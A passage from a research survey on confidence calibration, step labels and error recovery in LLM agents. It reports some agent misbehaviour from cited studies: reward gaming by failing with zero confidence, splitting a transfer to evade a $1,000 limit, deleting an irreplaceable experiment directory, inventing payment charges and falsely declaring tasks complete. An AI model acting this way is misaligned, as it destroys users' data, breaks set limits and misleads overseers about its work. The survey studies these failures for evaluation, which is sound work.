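*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) applied this kind of training to agents that search before answering. These agents take several steps but receive a reward for their final answer and a single stated confidence. With the RLCR reward, the smallest model's ECE on one question set fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%.

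The researchers blame an overlap in the rewards. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is correct or wrong, so an agent can avoid penalties by reliably failing and reporting zero confidence. Their alternative gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. With this reward, accuracy was 45.5% and ECE was 0.303. The trade-off arises because an agent, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence the event it is forecasting.

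The third method is calibration-aware policy optimisation (CAPO), which Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) present in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. It measures confidence by perplexity instead of asking the model to state it. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probability to the words of its own answer. CAPO trains the model so that correct answers have lower perplexity than wrong answers to the same question. The paper's AUROC compares answers within each question and then averages across questions, so a model cannot score well just by recognising which questions are hard.

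### Other signals that predict success

Confidence can be estimated from a record of the agent's run instead of from what the agent states. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) presents a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, in which a simple statistical model predicts success from up to 48 features of a completed run. Most of these features describe the probabilities that the agent's language model assigned to its own words, such as how they changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, and how high they were at the start and end. Others describe the structure of the run, such as the number of steps.

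This method improved both calibration and ranking on most tests, but the ranking gain was sometimes small. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, while AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. When the researchers instead trained the method on a different set of academic questions, AUROC on the exam was still 0.645, but ECE was 0.504. The forecasts were at the wrong overall level, perhaps because the success rate differed between the two sets of questions.

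The model's internal activations can predict outcomes better than these features. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. One of its methods averages the activations recorded at the end of each action, then trains a classifier to predict success. Another measures how the activations change during the run.

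One of these two methods had the highest AUROC in each of the nine combinations of model and task type, with the best scores ranging from 0.704 to 0.842. Holistic Trajectory Calibration scored between 0.575 and 0.800. The agents used deterministic settings, which left no varied attempts at the same task to compare, so some of the signal may reflect task difficulty. Both internal methods also summarise the whole run, so their scores come too late to prevent a mistake.

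Stated confidence can predict task success well at the end of a run. Across 15 model-benchmark pairs, Li and colleagues found that it had a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the final step. None of the signals they tested had a mean above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. A live monitor could not identify a run's halfway point, because that depends on when the run ends.

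The main prompt asked about the current search, but this does not seem to explain the weak early results. The researchers also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, using one model and two of the benchmarks, and both showed the same weak start and sharp rise at the end.

Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's early confidence is often about a line of search it later drops. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 95% as it found and checked the right person. On BrowseComp, one of the three benchmarks, agents changed direction in 86.8% of runs, and did so 8.5 times per run on average.

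On the hardest BrowseComp questions, one model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.490 just before the last change of direction and 0.742 five steps after it. This fits the explanation, although the later step is also closer to the final answer. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.655 and 0.781 for three models. The researchers suggest that early confidence is more informative there because commands alter files, which makes it harder to switch approaches.

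Some predictors detect failure much earlier. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a simple model predicted failure from the text of the first search and its result, in tests that included misleading search results. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicted eventual failure from activations in the first round of interaction. Liang and colleagues' small monitor had an AUROC of about 0.64 at the agent's fifth tool step, compared with 0.45 to 0.49 before training. Each agent attempted each task only once in that test, so the AUROC doesn't show whether the monitor could tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

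### What the outcome leaves out

The final outcome doesn't show which step was wrong. In the failed flight change, the labels don't mark step 4 as the error, though a model trained on many runs may still learn that unconfirmed changes tend to precede failure.

The final score can also omit harm done along the way. Suppose the agent reveals another passenger's travel plans before making the requested change correctly. If the grader checks only the final booking, Y = 1 and every step is labeled 1, including the breach of privacy. Even if Kaddour and colleagues' models had been perfectly calibrated about passing tests, a developer could have learned nothing from their confidence about damage that the tests did not cover.

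Scoring only the final answer can give full credit to faulty reasoning that got lucky and no credit to reasoning that was nearly correct. Wang and colleagues try to remove such cases from training by ignoring correct answers to which the original model assigned very low probability and wrong answers to which it assigned very high probability. This filter is rough, because it may also discard correct but unusual solutions.

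Outcome labels can be wrong. Mammen and colleagues found 19 database tasks with faulty reference answers and excluded them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge outcomes and found that it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample. If a grader mislabeled 5% of successes and 5% of failures, tasks with perfectly calibrated forecasts of 0.9 would appear to succeed only 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time. With 10% mislabeled, the figure would be 82%. An ECE of 0.031 against such a judge may therefore reflect agreement with the judge more than accuracy.

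Like a rollout value, a task forecast depends on what the agent does later, so updating the agent can make its earlier forecasts inaccurate. During Hathidara's TextWorld training, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, so forecasts that suited the original agent would have been too low for the trained one. The offline experiments have a related limitation, because their labels describe the success of the untrained agent that made the recordings.

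An agent's chance of final success also depends on how many steps it is allowed. Hathidara's online agents had up to 30 steps, Mammen and colleagues' had 10 turns, and Li and colleagues' had 80 tool calls. Suppose an agent searching a house for a mug has a 10% chance of finding it at each step. With 10 steps left, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 30 left, it is about 96%. The next action may be equally sensible in both cases, but a forecast of 0.96 would be much too high with only 10 steps left.

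## Correct steps in tasks that fail

An agent searching for a mug can look in one sensible place after another and run out of steps before finding it, so the task fails (Y = 0). Small chances of error at each step also add up over a long run, but in many failures a lenient grader would accept every step, or nearly every step.

If a task was possible at the start but the run failed, a survival label attributes the failure to exactly one step. Success cannot become possible again once it is lost, so the label changes from 1 to 0 only once. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, also treat the point of failure in a web task as well defined. They have a stronger model find it in each failed run and rewrite the steps from there. However, the step where success became impossible is often not where a person would look for the mistake.

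### Running out of steps and stopping too soon

*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) describes an agent that had to heat an apple and put it on a dining table. The agent put the apple in the microwave, closed the door, and later took the apple out and placed it, but never used the environment's heat command. It then repeated actions and produced empty outputs until it reached the 50-step limit.

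If finishing the task would have taken five more actions (pick up the apple, return to the microwave, heat it, go back and put it down), the task became impossible once only four steps were left. The survival label therefore marks step 46 as the error, although that step was just another pointless repeat. A strict-progress label would mark all the wasted steps wrong. The paper's own method for locating errors picked a detour at step 4.

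Some runs fail only because the step limit is too low. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, *CUARewardBench* (2025) lists a success rate for Claude Sonnet 4 of 31.3% when limited to 15 steps and 44.0% when limited to 50. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents on tasks that span several devices, 41.7% of failed runs used up their budget. In the other 58.3%, the agent declared the task complete when it wasn't.

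An agent can also stop with most of its budget left. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was given a full research project and ended the run after four turns. It wrote a hypothesis but no experiment code, then announced that it was "Ready for your next instruction". The hypothesis was a reasonable first step, so the error was the closing message, which anyone who labels only tool calls will miss.

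Telling agents to keep going is only a partial remedy, because some agents fail to declare that they are finished. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build whole code repositories, GPT-5 never declared itself finished on 84.5% of tasks. Qwen3-Thinking had the opposite problem and declared itself finished within 100 turns on 49.0% of tasks.

### Steps that nobody took

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave to a desktop agent over three weeks. One command was to save a Word file as a PDF. The agent found the export option and selected PDF, but never clicked the final Save button. GPT-5 left 431 of the commands partly done, and in those runs it completed an average of 68.3% of the required steps before failing.

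A missing step can be much harder to notice than an unclicked button. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The agent changed the login code, ran the relevant tests and stopped when they passed. It had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would keep working. The run counts as a success if it only has to pass the functional tests, but as a failure if it also has to be secure.

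Agents may omit required safety actions more often than they take forbidden ones. Feng and colleagues used another language model to label GLM-5.3 runs that passed the functional tests. It labeled 56.92% of them as missing a required safety action and 30.00% as containing a forbidden action.

A missing action can't be labelled, so a nearby step has to be blamed for the omission. Under a survival label, this is the last step, because the agent could have added the expiry check at any time before it stopped. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) compares the run with an ideal sequence and blames the first step that doesn't match the next one required. This catches the omission earlier, but it depends on the order of the reference solution, and the expiry check didn't have to happen at a fixed point. Someone also has to know that the action was required. The best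 of the 14 existing models that Feng and colleagues tested found only 49% of the missing actions.

### Mistaken plans and misread goals

In one *CUARewardBench* run, the user asked the agent to "enlarge the text on my screen", and the agent magnified the whole screen instead of increasing the font size. Opening the magnifier setting and switching it on would each achieve their immediate purpose, and these steps are wrong only because they follow the wrong plan.

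A stricter local-goal label would catch this if it took the purpose of each step from the user's request instead of the agent's plan. It would then mark the first step that pursued magnification as the error. The definition of a decisive error in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) picks out the same step, because it assumes that everything after the corrected step goes well. A survival label would place the error at the end of the run, since the agent could have switched the magnifier off and changed the font at any point before it stopped. The early step is the useful one for a developer who wants to improve the agent's planning.

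In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), human annotators labeled 1,019 runs of computer-using agents and attributed 86% of the failed runs at least partly to reasoning or planning errors.

An agent that misreads the goal can also take correct steps and still fail the task. *FAMA* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes a return when the customer wanted an exchange. Looking up the order is correct under either reading, so an inspector who sees only the actions would find no error until the return itself. If the agent wrote "the customer wants a refund" before the lookup, an inspector who also judges the reasoning could mark that step wrong. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) calls this "wrong-goal execution" and separates it from choosing the wrong tool, since the agent may take coherent and valid steps toward a goal the user didn't request. It also treats asking the user for clarification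 as an action, so a label based on this idea could count acting on an ambiguous request without asking as an error.

### Broken rules and broken environments

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent under a limit of $1,000 per transaction. When a $2,000 correction was needed, the agent made two $1,000 transfers, which together evaded the limit although each was within it.

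A checker that looks at one call at a time will pass both transfers. *AgentLTL* (2026) instead checks each new call together with all the calls before it, using rules about their order and number. With a rule that allows one transfer per correction, it would block the second transfer and treat that step as the error. But the agent had already said it would split the payment, so a judge that reads its reasoning could object before any money moved.

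A task can also fail because of its environment. Suppose the airline's agent finds the last seat on Saturday morning and asks the customer to confirm, as the airline requires. While the customer is replying, someone else buys the seat. Success became impossible after the agent asked for confirmation, so the survival label marks that request as a mistake, even though the agent was following the rules. A stricter label makes things worse here. The agent is at fault only if it handles the problem badly, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) accordingly counts failing to deal with a tool error as a mistake.

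Researchers can remove some of these cases before labelling, as Sun and colleagues did with runs that had network failures or frozen programs. Faulty tasks and faulty graders are harder to eliminate. Ishmam and Marino attributed 8 to 12 of the 309 runs to these faults for each training method where they had labels.

### What AgentProcessBench found

AgentProcessBench shows how often correct steps occur in failed runs. Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four sources: HotpotQA, τ²-bench, GAIA (research questions that require web searches and files) and BFCL (a test of tool use over several turns). Five agents (two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) attempted every task, producing 1,000 runs, of which 528 failed. People labelled each of the 8,509 steps in these runs +1, 0 or −1. The annotators agreed 89.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, where 0 is chance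 agreement and 1 is perfect.

| Source | Failed runs (of 250) | Steps labelled +1, failed runs | Steps labelled +1, successful runs | Average steps, failed | Average steps, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89 | 25.5% | 82.3% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GAIA | 167 | 27.1% | 80.9% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| BFCL | 148 | 64.3% | 91.8% | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| τ²-bench | 124 | 47.3% | 89.3% | 15.8 | 12.6 |

Nearly two thirds of the steps in failed BFCL runs were correct, compared with about a quarter in failed HotpotQA runs. The timing of errors probably explains part of the difference. On HotpotQA and GAIA, many runs went wrong at the first step, often with a malformed tool call or a poor search strategy. On τ²-bench, the first error tended to come later, after the agent had made useful progress.

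Fan and colleagues' labelling rule counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, so one early error can produce a long series of wrong steps. The high share of wrong steps in failed runs therefore can't establish their conclusion that failure comes from an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single one.

The same rule helps explain why the smallest agent, Qwen3-4B, had a relatively high share of correct steps despite having the lowest success rate. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on both measures, but Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B tended to end difficult tasks early. An agent that takes two correct steps, makes a mistake and stops has 67% of its steps correct. If it makes the same mistake but continues for seven more steps that depend on it, 20% of its steps are correct.

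Fan and colleagues present *first-error accuracy* as a fairer measure. It is the share of runs in which a judge puts the first −1 on the same step as the human annotators, or agrees with them that there is none. Each run counts once, so the steps after the first mistake make no difference. But this measure evaluates the judge rather than the agent, so it doesn't correct Qwen3-4B's misleadingly high share of correct steps. To compare agents, researchers could report the position of the first error, which is step 3 in both examples above. An agent that stops before making any mistake has no first error, so they would also need to report the success rate.

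Current models have difficulty finding the first error. Of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested as judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on did best. It matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but its first-error accuracy was only 65.8%. The strongest judges also tended to give +1 too often, so a developer who relies on them will see even more apparently correct steps in failed runs.

### Are step correctness and success "orthogonal"?

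Annotators for *CUARewardBench* judged 272 OSWorld runs, 139 successful and 133 failed, and labelled 182 good and 164 bad actions. They deliberately included good actions from failed runs and bad actions from successful ones, on the grounds that "trajectory success and step correctness are orthogonal".

Step correctness does not determine task success, or the reverse, but calling the two statistically unrelated would contradict the benchmark's definition, which counts an action as correct if it raises the probability of success and incorrect if it lowers it. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that leads to success 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. Half of its runs succeed, and the correct action appears in 80% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones.

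The benchmark's counts can't show how strong the relation is in practice, because the annotators chose which actions to label. They looked for good actions that were not obvious and bad ones that seemed reasonable, and largely left out redundant actions.

AgentProcessBench labels every step, so it gives a better estimate. About 45% of steps in failed runs were correct, compared with 88% in successful runs, after weighting its four sources by number of runs and average length. This gives a correlation of roughly 0.44 between step correctness and task success. The rule that carries errors forward probably raises the correlation, since an uncorrected mistake often ruins the task and causes later steps to be labeled negative.

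*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) makes the opposite error. It trains a model to inspect runs and rewards it for labelling every step of a successful run as correct. But in AgentProcessBench, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong.

Step correctness and task success are imperfectly related, so judging both can be useful. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, taking the first attempt it considered successful gave 56.6% accuracy. Using its step labels to choose among all those it considered successful gave 64.2%.

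### How the same confidence scores on each target

The AgentProcessBench figures also allow a rough calculation of how correct steps in failed tasks affect confidence scores. A monitor that gave a confidence of 1 to every correct step and 0 to every other step would be perfect against the step labels, with a Brier score of 0 and an AUROC of 1.

The same monitor does worse when its confidence is scored against the outcome of each run. Its mean confidence is about 0.63, but only 41% of the steps belong to successful runs, so it looks overconfident by 0.22. Its AUROC falls to 0.72 and its Brier score rises to 0.31. Even though the monitor identifies correct steps perfectly, a constant forecast of 0.41 would have a better Brier score, 0.24.

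The mismatch is greatest where failed runs contain many correct steps. Across all runs, the signed gap against the outcome would be about +0.32 on BFCL and +0.05 on HotpotQA. Among failed runs alone, any confidence above zero looks too high, so a set of failures can't show that an agent is overconfident about its tasks.

The monitor scores poorly mostly because its confidence is on the wrong scale for predicting whether a run succeeds. About 57% of the correct steps and 13% of the incorrect steps belonged to successful runs. If the monitor stated 0.57 for correct steps and 0.13 for incorrect ones, instead of 1 and 0, its Brier score against the outcome would be 0.19, which is better than the constant forecast. But 0.57 would be far too low as its confidence that a correct step is correct.

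## Wrong steps in tasks that succeed, and errors that can be undone

Suppose an agent has to get a contract to a colleague, Maria Lopez, by noon. It opens an invoice by mistake, notices and closes it. It attaches last year's contract to an email, but sees the date before sending and swaps in the right one. Then it sends the email to Mario Lopez in another department, who forwards it to Maria. She gets the contract in time, so Y = 1, even though the agent took three wrong steps.

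Opening the invoice was *harmless* because nothing later depended on it. Attaching the old contract would have ruined the task if the agent hadn't *repaired* the mistake. The agent never noticed the wrong address and succeeded only because it was *lucky* in who received the email.

*AgentLens* calls coding runs "lucky passes" when they reach a working fix through brittle trial and error. Some right answers on GSM8K also come from flawed calculations.

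### The size of an error

A step label gives all three mistakes a 0. To tell them apart, researchers can measure how far each one lowers the chance of success:

error size = P(success) just before the step − P(success) just after it

Suppose the chance of success is 0.70 before the wrong step. Opening the wrong file may lower it to 0.65, because it uses up a step and might mislead the agent. Emailing the wrong person may lower it to 0.05, which is the chance that the task succeeds by luck. The drops are 0.05 and 0.65, so the second is 13 times as large. Yet both errors get a step label of 0 and a survival label of 1, since success is still possible after either.

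These probabilities are rollout values, and measuring small errors takes many continuations. Researchers would need about 700 continuations from before the step and 700 from after it for a difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error. Ten from each would normally be enough to detect a difference of 0.65.

The chance of success can fall without the agent making an error, for example when another customer buys the last Saturday seat, so someone still has to judge whether the step was wrong. If it was, the size of the fall shows how much the error mattered.

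### Undoing the damage and finishing the task

An agent achieves *local recovery* when it undoes the damage from an error, and *task recovery* when the task succeeds despite the error. Swapping the attachment is a local recovery even if the agent then misses the noon deadline. The misdirected email ends in task recovery without local recovery, because Mario has still seen the contract. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes a worse case, in which an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find and then completed its task. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run.

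Researchers use different rules for deciding when an agent has undone an error. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) apply a strict test to agents that operate a desktop computer. They take a recorded run that reliably succeeds, disrupt it partway through and have the agent try to restore the state before the disruption. The restored screen must match the one from before the disruption, and replaying the rest of the recorded actions must still complete the task. The replay can expose damage that the screen doesn't show, such as a changed configuration file.

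*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule that counts a valid alternative route as a recovery. Under this rule, an agent that gets around a broken form by using another page has recovered. The agent could still fail the replay test, because the recorded clicks were meant for the original page.

Duan and colleagues studied errors that arose naturally in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 or GPT-5. Two language models marked each error and whether the agent later resolved it without help, and three researchers checked every annotation. Of the 1,403 errors found, the agents repaired 725 (52%). The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the longest took 78. In 172 cases, the agent resolved the error without any visible sign of having recognised it.

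The researchers then compared repairs with outcomes in the 727 runs that contained errors:

| Errors the agent repaired | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Two in five runs with every error repaired still failed. One in five runs with no repairs succeeded, presumably because the errors were harmless or the agent was lucky. The gap between local recovery and task recovery was even larger in ALFWorld, where about six in ten runs undid their first error but at most one in ten succeeded.

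### Does repair cause success?

The agents repaired errors where they could, not at random, and probably did so more often on easy tasks. The difference between 60.0% and 20.6% therefore does not measure the effect of repairing errors.

Suppose an agent makes one error on each of 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and repairs 80 of the errors on easy tasks and 20 of those on hard tasks. Suppose also that repair makes no difference, so the agent completes 70% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones either way. Then 58% of the 100 runs with a repair succeed (56 easy tasks and 2 hard ones), compared with 22% of the 100 runs without one (14 easy and 8 hard). Task difficulty alone could therefore produce a gap almost as large as the one Duan and colleagues found.

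Repair surely helps in many runs, since an error that leaves the wrong figure in the final document will make the task fail unless the agent corrects it. The data don't show how much of the gap comes from repair.

The 18.0% success rate for partial repair is also hard to interpret. A run can be partly repaired only if the agent made at least two errors, so this group probably includes more of the long, troubled runs. Its low success rate therefore doesn't mean that partial repair is useless.

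An experiment could start from the same error many times and vary only whether someone repairs it. Bang and colleagues did something similar with tasks that EvoCUA-32B, an open computer-use model, had failed. They used a language model to find where each run went wrong, then let the agent retry up to five times, either from the beginning or from a point partway through the run, such as the step before the error. For the same number of attempts, resuming partway succeeded more often than starting over, especially when attempts were few. But starting over also removes the error, so this comparison shows the benefit of keeping the good work done before the error, not what would have happened if the agent had continued with the error in place.

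### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures* examines 2,518 runs on software engineering, command-line and bioinformatics tasks. Its annotators marked a step as wrong only if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. The paper counts a run as a recovery if the agent later solved the task, whether or not it repaired the mistake. By this measure, agents failed to recover in 69.5% of the runs with a mistake and recovered in the other 343.

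Noticing the mistake made little difference to whether agents solved the task. In software engineering, they solved it in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed the mistake. On command-line tasks, they succeeded in 18% of runs where they noticed it and 16% where they didn't. Pooling the tasks makes noticing look harmful, because agents noticed more of their mistakes on command-line tasks, where they rarely recovered. A language model judged from the agents' written reasoning whether they had noticed a mistake, so it may have missed some cases.

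The paper attributes the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback, since a failing software test can expose a bug that the agent's own reasoning missed. This is plausible, but the tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

Wrong steps tended to cluster. On software engineering tasks, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. On command-line tasks, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. The researchers conclude that one error makes the next more likely, although some of the clustering could come from hard tasks on which the agent errs repeatedly for the same reason.

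At these rates, a streak of wrong steps would have lasted about 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 on command-line tasks. Agents therefore often returned to correct steps soon after a mistake, without necessarily undoing the damage. About 84% of failed runs ended on a step labelled correct, and the paper calls these silent failures. An accurate step confidence would be high at the end of such a run, even though the task had failed.

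Some silent failures involve no earlier mistake. The annotators found no single first mistake in about 43% of the failed runs, and a run whose steps are all labelled correct counts as silent by definition.

### When an error stops being recoverable

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, using seven models and three agent programs. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked the decisive error, the point of no return (after which they saw no successful correction) and the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one. The median decisive error came at step 7, the point of no return around step 12 and the first visible sign around step 16.

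The agent usually had fewer steps to repair a decisive error than the five that separate the first two medians. Within a run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. The two were the same step in 39% of failed runs, and the gap was more than ten steps in about a fifth of the runs.

These times describe what the agents did, not what they could have done. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they call an error unrecoverable when they observed no recovery from it, which doesn't prove that recovery was impossible. In one run, an agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, so the agent built every page in the wrong directory. The annotators put the point of no return at step 6, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Even then, the agent might have saved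 the task by moving the finished pages into the repository, in which case the survival label was still 1.

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, with a median recovery time of five steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, only 23% of the solved command-line runs contained a mistake, although both papers draw on the same published collection of Terminal-Bench runs. The figures probably differ mainly because the papers define errors differently. Zhao and colleagues count any problematic step, including one that the agent quickly corrects, while *Locating Hidden Failures* counts a step only if it leads away from a solution.

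In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of delay more directly. Six agents attempted 184 long tasks on a simulated personal computer, and the researchers collected 619 failed runs. In each run, annotators found the decisive error and removed any unrelated earlier mistakes. The researchers then replayed the run to the error, or to a point between 5 and 25 steps after it, and let the same agent continue without telling it anything was wrong.

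| Steps taken since the error | GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 | Three weaker open models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 of 137 succeeded (23%) | 16 of 482 (3.3%) |
| 5 | 17 of 86 (20%) | 7 of 397 (1.8%) |
| 10 | 11 of 66 (17%) | 5 of 335 (1.5%) |
| 15 | 6 of 45 (13%) | 3 of 275 (1.1%) |
| 20 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 2 of 217 (0.9%) |
| 25 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 161 |

One likely reason for the decline is that later work builds on the error. While auditing subscriptions, an agent skipped the real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post, so correcting the post alone would not have been enough. The agents could also see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps they could no longer see the one that showed the error.

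The zeros in the last row should be read with some caution, because the three strongest agents had only 19 attempts at that distance. The mix of errors also changes from row to row, since a run could supply a later starting point only if it was long enough and its error was not yet obvious. All the success rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary errors, because the researchers included a task only if the agent had failed it three times from the beginning.

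Hu and colleagues also ran every starting point with two kinds of hint. Without a hint, the three strongest agents succeeded in 18% of attempts. Telling them that an earlier error existed raised this to 24%, and telling them what it was and where it had happened raised it to 37%. The researchers controlled the hints and started each version from the same state, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the 727 runs. When an error had spread from one application to another, agents given the location hint went back to the right application in 93% of attempts, up from 33%, but only about one in ten of those that went back completed the task.

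### Why "recoverable" describes a situation

Whether an agent can recover from an error depends partly on the agent. Hu and colleagues trained one of the weaker models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on examples of successful recoveries. Its recovery rate from the same errors and computer states, without hints, rose from 0.35% to 10.33%. Training it on ordinary successful runs instead improved its performance on tasks started from the beginning but left its recovery rate at 0.35%.

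*GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested six models on tasks based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. GPT-6 Astra was making progress again within ten decisions of its first error in 65.7% of cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 49.3%. The other four models did so in between 21.6% and 25.6% of cases. Each model was recovering from its own errors, so this comparison is less controlled than the one before and after training.

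Instructions also affect how often agents restore an earlier state. Bang and colleagues found that agents rarely did so when they carried on with the task, but succeeded more than ten times as often when told to go back and shown the state to restore.

Repairing an error may also help an agent repair later ones in the same run. Duan and colleagues found that after repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. They suggest that agents can reuse what worked before. Another possible explanation is that the first error was of a type the agent already found easy to repair.

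In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) propose a measure that distinguishes failures due to a weak agent from failures that no agent could avoid. Their *expected recovery regret* is the extra loss an agent incurs compared with the best possible policy facing the same kinds of failure. If even the best policy would fail, the agent's failure adds nothing to its regret. The best possible policy is unknown in practice, so they compare each agent with the best agent they tested, under the same tools and budget.

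Whether an agent can undo an error also depends on how many steps it has left. Suppose a repair takes three steps and the rest of the task takes five. With ten steps left, the agent must notice the error within two steps. With 20 left, it has 12 steps to notice. If the repair grows longer as more work comes to depend on the error, the agent must notice it sooner.

Finally, whether an error can be undone depends on when the agent notices it. If the agent attaches last year's contract to an email, it can easily swap the file before sending. Afterwards, it can send the right version, but the recipient may already have read the old one. One therefore can't tell from the action alone whether an error is recoverable.

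### Low confidence at a repaired error

Suppose an agent makes one error in each of 100 runs and states a step confidence of 0.1 at every error. It later repairs them all, and 60 of the runs succeed, the rate that Duan and colleagues found when agents repaired every error. A second agent makes the same errors and repairs, with the same results, but states 0.9 at each error. Their scores at those 100 steps are:

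| Confidence at the error | Signed gap, step label | Brier, step label | Signed gap, outcome | Brier, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.10 | 0.01 | −0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | +0.90 | 0.81 | +0.30 | 0.33 |

Every one of these steps was wrong, so the first agent's low confidence is almost exactly right as a prediction of step correctness. If confidence is scored against task success instead, that agent looks badly underconfident, and the agent that missed all 100 errors gets the better Brier score.

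The two targets agree much more closely when the agent doesn't repair its errors. If only 20.6% of the runs had succeeded, the Brier scores against the outcome would have been 0.17 for a confidence of 0.1 and 0.65 for a confidence of 0.9. The better an agent is at repairing its mistakes, the more underconfident its accurate step confidences will look when scored against the outcome.

A task forecast should depend on how serious the error is. If the agent opens the wrong file, the step confidence should be close to 0, but the task forecast should fall only slightly, say from 0.70 to 0.65. If it emails the wrong person, both the step confidence and the task forecast should be low.

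## Why step confidences do not multiply into task confidence

If an agent states a confidence of 0.95 at each of 20 steps, multiplying them seems to give a forecast for the whole task of about 0.36 (0.95²⁰). *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) uses this multiplication in its formal account of the problem. In its derivation, the probability that a run is free of critical errors is the confidence in the current step times the probability that the run was free of them before that step.

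### When success requires every step

Multiplying step confidences assumes that the step labels are composable, meaning that the task succeeds exactly when every step does. Lin and colleagues call this the absorbing-failure convention, because under it no later step can repair a failed one. The convention doesn't hold for agents that retry a failed tool call or change a bad plan.

Repaired errors make the product of step confidences too low. In the 100 runs where an agent stated 0.1 at an error it later repaired, 60 tasks succeeded. Even if the agent had been certain of every other step, the product for each run would have been only 0.1. Missing steps make the product too high. The agent that selected PDF in the export menu but never clicked Save took only correct steps, so accurate step confidences would multiply to nearly 1 even though the task failed.

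Multiplying step accuracies also underestimates task success in grade-school math. The model that Mavi and colleagues trained on GSM8K had a step accuracy of 47.6%, and problems took about five steps. Multiplying that accuracy over five steps gives a success rate of about 2%, but the model got 65.6% of the final answers right.

The product of step confidences also can't rise during a run, because no factor is greater than 1, but a good forecast of task success often should. For example, the chance of success goes up when the airline's agent finds a free seat on Saturday and the customer agrees to the change.

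Survival labels always satisfy the assumption, but estimating them requires forecasting the task's outcome. Some tasks satisfy it with ordinary step labels, such as a quiz that is passed only if every answer is right. Even when the assumption holds, multiplying the step confidences can give the wrong confidence for the task.

### Two coins

Calibration means the same thing for steps and tasks. Step confidences are calibrated if a share p of the steps given confidence p are right, and task forecasts are calibrated if a share r of the runs given forecast r at step t succeed. Lin and colleagues require task forecasts to be calibrated at each step number separately, so that forecast errors at early steps can't cancel those at late steps.

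Multiplying calibrated step confidences doesn't always give a calibrated task confidence. For example, an agent might take two steps that both succeed if a single toss of a fair coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 0.25, but the task, which requires both steps to succeed, succeeds with probability 0.5.

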